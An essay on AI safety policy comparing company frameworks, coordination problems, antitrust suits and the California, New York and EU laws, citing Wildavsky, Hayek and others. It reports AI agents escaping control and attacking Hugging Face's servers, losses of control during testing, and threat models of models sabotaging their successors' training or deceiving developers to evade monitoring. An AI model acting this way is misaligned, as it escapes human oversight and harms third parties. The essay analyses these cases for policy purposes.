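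Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it, while resilience means being able to recover from dangers after they appear, including unexpected ones. He thought anticipation made sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack one of these kinds of knowledge, he thought they should put more of their effort into resilience, and if they lack both, they should rely mainly on it.

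By this standard, it makes more sense for a safety framework to cover models that help novices make biological weapons, because that danger is fairly specific and developers have at least a partial remedy in their classifiers. For dangers that nobody has listed, Wildavsky would advise spending less on prediction and more on hospitals, backup systems and people who can respond quickly. Even prevention that works 99 percent of the time will probably miss some failures, and Mengesha similarly complains that current frameworks concentrate on prevention and include little about what companies and governments would do together if it failed.

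But Mengesha doesn't share Wildavsky's confidence in trial and error. Nuclear safety and pandemic planning improved over decades, partly because people learned from accidents. If AI can do more damage and leaves less time to respond, learning this way becomes "undesirable or infeasible".

Extinction is the extreme case. Wildavsky argued that a system stays safe as a whole because its parts can take risks and fail, much as an economy can benefit when badly run firms go bankrupt. That reasoning doesn't cover an error that destroys the whole system, because no one would be left to use the lesson.

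An error can also become permanent because nobody notices it. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a future catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic is most concerned about models used inside AI companies, which might manipulate how their successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety. According to the policy, sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Trial and error fails in this case even though everyone survives the error, because no one knows there is anything to correct.

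A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for the next ten years, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would bring no benefits and do harm worth 300. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, which is better than never releasing it. But if a year's research would reveal whether the system is dangerous, the developer could wait and release it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average. The table compares this with a case in which people could undo the damage, limiting the total harm to 30.

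| If the system is dangerous | Release now | Wait a year and learn the truth | Wait a year, learn nothing, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent (300) | 20 | 72 | 12 |
| People can undo it (30) | 74 | 72 | 66 |

If people can undo the harm, releasing the system is slightly better than delaying it for a year of research, even if the research succeeds completely. This is Wildavsky's point. If they can't undo it, waiting is much better, provided they learn something from it. With these figures, the research needs about a 13 percent chance of success to justify the delay. Much of the disagreement between Wildavsky's followers and advocates of caution is therefore about whether people can learn enough about AI's dangers without releasing it.

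Anthropic's six-week delay is easier to defend on these grounds because the company gave it a purpose. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company that waits a fixed time and then proceeds regardless of what it has found is in the last column.

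Wildavsky's followers can reasonably reply that mistaken restraint can also do permanent harm. It can delay a medicine that AI would have discovered, and people can die waiting for it. A careful developer that stops may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. Governments also find it hard to repeal rules once companies and officials depend on them.

All this is true, but most of the harm from delay builds up month by month. People who realize they have been too cautious can still prevent the rest of it, which nobody can do after an extinction. The reply is strongest against restraint that would also be hard to end, such as a ban that let one government keep the best AI for itself and use it to stay in power. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for a delay that someone will review than for one that nobody can lift.

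### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the safeguard's $3 million cost may come from competition. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million to build, and a company that installs it loses another $2 million in sales if its rival does not. If both companies install it, neither loses sales. The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither company installing it. The figures include the $2 million that the company expects to save by avoiding its share of a disaster.

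| | Rival installs it | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company installs it | +1 | −1 |
| Company does not | +2 | 0 |

Both companies are better off if both install the safeguard than if neither does. But each gains by leaving it out, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied this comparison to the whole industry in July. It quoted Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." It also described two obstacles: roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and both companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

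A company can try to escape the dilemma by promising to install the safeguard if its rival does. If both promise this and can check that the other complies, neither can hope for the +2, and both should prefer +1 to nothing. But this works only because the safeguard costs less to build than the $2 million it saves each company. If it cost $2.5 million, each would lose $500,000 when both installed it. Neither would then want the agreement, even though society would still gain $20 million from each safeguard, because conditional promises don't make companies pay for harm to outsiders.

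Anthropic's current policy includes promises of this kind in an appendix. All except the promise to try to match rivals' better precautions apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it, for instance, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

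One promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. So if the company is three months ahead and its rivals keep working, it has promised at most about three months of delay.

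The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then do at least as well as they do, and delay until it can. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. So neither promise requires a delay in the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one company is reckless. In such a race, Anthropic's executives decide whether to pause.

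If every developer adopted the same appendix, it could help keep careful companies careful but would do much less to make careless ones improve. Companies that were all careful would have to stay that way, because each would be bound by the others' good conduct. If they were all careless and in a close race, none would be obliged to improve, since each could point to the others' carelessness.

It also depends on what a company can find out about its competitors, which is another knowledge problem. Developers keep their best models and much of their safety work secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen and will have to use its judgment. It hopes that companies will publish clear demonstrations of their precautions, so that others can see they are not the only ones taking them.

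Conditions can also weaken a promise. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had earlier said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of stating such a condition openly, but observes that this one relaxed a commitment without reducing harm. GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, it still preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. That seems right, though an honest account of why a company can't be careful alone is also a good argument for getting other companies to be careful too.

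Paul Christiano drew this conclusion in 2023, when safety frameworks were only weeks old. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, supported the frameworks. He thought a company could defensibly continue developing AI if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to growing danger. But he didn't think voluntary policies could replace regulation. In his view, some developers would never adopt them, nobody would adequately supervise those that did, and the public ought to demand more safety than companies would choose.

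The last of these reasons is again the externality, and it would hold even if every developer adopted a framework and followed it. Anthropic has since come close to agreeing. Its policy says that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

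Christiano estimated that very good frameworks, effectively implemented, could reduce the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. Some readers thought this was far too optimistic because even a pause of several years might not be enough to solve the hardest technical problems. Christiano replied that a pause could last much longer if the evidence of danger was strong. He also said he had assumed that governments would cooperate internationally to regulate AI.

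## Does the answer change when frameworks are shared or required by law?

Christiano wanted governments to regulate every developer, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. Either step would leave individual companies with fewer choices. The case for company frameworks relies on those choices, because a developer can copy a rival's better idea only if the rival was free to try it.

In 1945 Hayek called planning by organized industries, which he equated with monopoly, a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. He didn't explain there what was wrong with it, but the rest of his argument suggests some reasons. When an industry plans together, a customer who knows something its members don't has no other seller to turn to, and a member who thinks the plan is wrong can't try anything else.

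AI developers can cooperate to different degrees. A company that copies a rival's published safeguard keeps its freedom to decide, because it can drop the safeguard next month. Companies that exchange test methods still decide for themselves what to do about the results. Companies that adopt common thresholds no longer set their own, and those that agree to slow down give up a much bigger decision. A legal duty binds even companies that never agreed to it, though how much choice it leaves them depends on what it requires.

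### Exchanging tests and adopting the same one

Companies exchange information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It also publishes reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't decide which models its members may release.

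Developers need a channel like this because a security team has to know how a new jailbreak works to block it, and prices don't convey that information. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and that a government or private governance body therefore has to act as the intermediary. A forum that the companies run themselves is probably less independent than the intermediary Ball has in mind.

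Sharing tests is also different from agreeing on one test. Suppose five companies have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each company uses its own test. Each test has a 20 percent chance of being unable to detect the ability, independently of the others.

| | A given company misses it | At least one company misses it | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs only its own test | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
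| All adopt the same test | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each runs all five tests | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If a single mistaken release can cause a disaster, the middle column matters most, and having different tests does little to protect the public unless companies share them. Adopting one test helps, but running everyone's tests helps far more, which requires companies to keep developing different ones. The real gain would be smaller because tests tend to share weaknesses, and a model that can detect one of them may be able to detect all five. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time, at least one of the five will do so about 23 percent of the time.

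Common thresholds are a harder choice. They would let outsiders compare companies' promises and help a company tell whether a rival had met the conditions in a promise like Anthropic's. But Anthropic has already had to clarify or redefine several of its own thresholds, and it could do so within weeks because it needed nobody else's consent. If five companies had to agree on every change, they would probably keep a bad threshold for longer, and all five would be using it.

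### The slowdown that subscribers took to court

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paid subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

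The four companies had not commented when the first reports appeared. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, suggesting that the government should mediate such discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. News coverage of the case seems to have stopped soon after the filing, so its current status is unclear.

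Much depends on whether the executives agreed to anything. Saying publicly that a rival's essay is right is much weaker than promising to delay a particular model, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November was its own decision. If the companies did make a firm agreement, though, the plaintiffs would have a point that Hayek would recognize. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so every developer would save money if they all trained less often, even if AI posed no danger. An outsider could not easily tell whether the companies had agreed out of caution or to save money. Nor could anyone find out whether the slower pace had been necessary, because no company would be moving at the old pace for comparison.

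That last loss matters less for safety than it would for bread, since competition reveals little about rare disasters. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they can't escape it by acting alone. The plaintiffs sued as subscribers, who lose from a slower product. If the slowdown prevented a catastrophe, people who have never paid for a chatbot would benefit too, but the proposed class doesn't include them.

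Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies jointly asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, attacked "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful for-profit technology companies. Hayek made more or less the same complaint about the "halfway house" of delegating planning to organized industries, and he too would have preferred a general law that applies equally to everyone.

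### What the law makes companies write

The laws passed so far leave developers freer than a firm agreement to slow down would. *California SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of them must write, publish and follow its own framework, which has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards.

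New York followed with the RAISE Act, then amended it to match California's law more closely. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists nearly the same topics and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

In Europe, the AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code writes its own framework but must keep it "state-of-the-art". According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the EU's AI Office could start enforcing the Act's rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

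| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, with reasons |
| How it may revise them | Freely, but it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The same | It must update them when needed and log how and why |
| If it breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | It risks losing the code as proof of compliance, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

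Under either state law, a developer could drop a promise to pause much as Anthropic dropped its own in February. It would have to publish the new text and explain the change, which Anthropic did anyway. These laws therefore preserve most of a company's freedom to correct its mistakes and to abandon its commitments.

California's fines are too small to make much difference. Even the smallest company required to write a framework takes in about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Unless the state counted many violations, the fine would hardly deter a developer that thought a week's lead over its rivals was worth breaking a promise. European fines could be far larger.

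Penalties for breaking one's own rules also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that writes "we will consider pausing if a model passes this test" can almost never be in breach, unlike one that writes "we will pause." A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the documents that satisfy the law, as Anthropic does. This lets it experiment with ambitious promises without legal risk, but a state may then be unable to enforce the promises people care about most.

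California's law does more for these companies' employees. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its work poses a substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and share the reports with directors every quarter. The channel would help an employee who has found a danger and doesn't know whom to tell. But outside evaluators aren't among the protected recipients, so this protection wouldn't cover a researcher who talked to METR.

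### Which guesses the laws freeze

Supporters of these laws know that rules can outlast the beliefs behind them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They think California's law eases this dilemma because companies, which have much of the expertise, design the precautions and disclose their evidence, while the government checks what they say. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

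This answers much of Dickinson's complaint that statutes turn guesses into rules, because legislators have left most of the guessing to the companies. But legislators had to guess some things themselves, such as which companies to cover and which incidents a company must report.

California's guess about incidents failed within months. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and it recognizes four kinds:

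- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

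Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though a reader might think it comes close to the fourth kind. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

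Hayek would not have been surprised that the lawmakers struggled to foresee what the first serious loss of control would look like. They pictured either deaths or a cunning deception. A simpler rule would have served them better, such as requiring a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, regardless of the harm. Companies could apply that rule without predicting what a catastrophe would look like, and it would capture the near misses from which companies and governments can learn the most.

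California's law has a procedure for updating some definitions, but changing what counts as an incident is up to the legislature. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. New York copied California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, but its regulators can write their own rules, including extra reporting requirements, so they could probably fix the gap without a new statute. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such broad power and that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. If both laws survive, people may find out which state's deadline produces better reports, but in April the firm thought both could be prime targets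 for the Trump administration's effort to override state AI laws.

Computing thresholds also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the European code assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Ball adds that such thresholds can miss frontier models. Many thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Ball would rather regulate companies than models, since companies change more slowly.

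In one respect, the European code requires more foresight than an if-then commitment does. A company that signs the code has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. The code accepts ranges or probability distributions and asks for the assumptions and uncertainties behind them, so a company can honestly give a very vague estimate and avoid the pretense of knowledge that Hayek attacked.

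The code also leaves room for discovery. If a developer achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by other means, regulators should recognize this as progress and consider it for wider adoption. Staff at the AI Office then have to judge whether the results are as good, and the drafters doubted that the office had enough people for this. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that no one was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

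### California's case against OpenAI

When the new law turned out not to cover the July attack, California used existing laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

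The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI can contest these claims in court.

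This is roughly the case-by-case approach that Dickinson recommended. Nobody had to predict in 2025 how an AI agent might cause trouble in 2026, because companies already had a duty not to mislead the public or endanger it. This approach also gives a company's safety promises some legal weight, even if no AI statute requires them.

But general law works only after something has gone wrong, and the state still has to find out what happened. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's description of what it received instead, including "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the company had the knowledge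 and the state couldn't get it by asking. A company under investigation has a reason to say as little as possible, so the state would probably learn more from a routine duty to report near misses than from a subpoena.

### Making companies plan

Before AI safety frameworks existed, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied laws that make companies write their own rules. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), they explained that a government can require companies to use a particular technology or method, to achieve a particular result, or to study their own risks and make a plan. They thought the third kind of requirement was most useful when companies differ so much that no single method suits them all and when officials can't easily measure the results.

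Food safety is one of their examples. Under American rules, a fish processor has to work out where contamination could occur in its own plant, set limits at those points (such as a maximum storage temperature), and keep records. The processor supplies the knowledge, since it knows where its refrigerators fail. Inspectors check the plan and the records but don't have to design the plant.

SB 53 applies much the same method to AI, and it can fail in the same ways. A company may write a plan to satisfy the inspector and then ignore it, or write a weak one that the inspector doesn't know enough to question. There is some evidence that such laws can work anyway. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear found that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. But Bennear could compare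 the factories because they reported their releases in pounds. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety framework prevented, so it would be much harder to discover that AI companies' plans weren't reducing risk.

### Private certifiers and private regulators

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and proposes having private bodies check developers instead. The government would authorize and oversee several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that a private body certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

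Ball borrows a distinction from Hayek's later work between an order with a common goal and one with only common procedures, and wants the second kind. The government would not have to know which safety method is best. Developers would supply most of the knowledge, the private bodies would check it, and competition among them would reveal better ways of checking.

The proposal depends heavily on the certifiers because it weakens another motive for care, the threat of lawsuits. In the earlier example, the safeguard saved the company $2 million by protecting it from its share of the losses in a possible disaster. If half of that share came from lawsuits and certification ruled those out, the safeguard would save it only $1 million. The company would then be less inclined to buy the safeguard, unless its certifier insisted. A developer that dislikes a strict certifier could choose another or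 leave the system. Ball includes measures to keep certifiers from lowering their standards to attract developers, but that danger exists in any system where companies choose who judges them. The protection from lawsuits also wouldn't cover an attack by a developer's own agents during testing, since no customer misused anything.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would make such oversight compulsory. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments choose the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods. A government could withdraw the license of one that failed. The regulators would supply the technical knowledge, partly by paying experts salaries that governments can't match, and officials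 would check only the results.

This would work well for self-driving cars, because a government can set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles and count the crashes. It would work less well for catastrophic risk, because a lax private regulator and an excellent one would probably both report zero disasters for years. Officials would then have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise they had hoped the regulators would supply.

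Private regulators would also have very few customers. If five developers shared three regulators, most of the regulators would have only one or two clients, and a regulator with two would lose about half its income if one left. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky mortgage securities while the banks that sold them paid the agencies' fees. A government could reduce the temptation to be lenient by assigning developers to regulators or collecting the fees itself, but developers would then have less chance to reward a regulator that had found a better method.

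All of these designs draw on the same small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one author has joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives companies' incident reports, while Ball, who advised on it, went to OpenAI. The state gains from hiring someone who understands the subject. But people who know enough to check a developer have a reason to be lenient when they can expect to work for one later.
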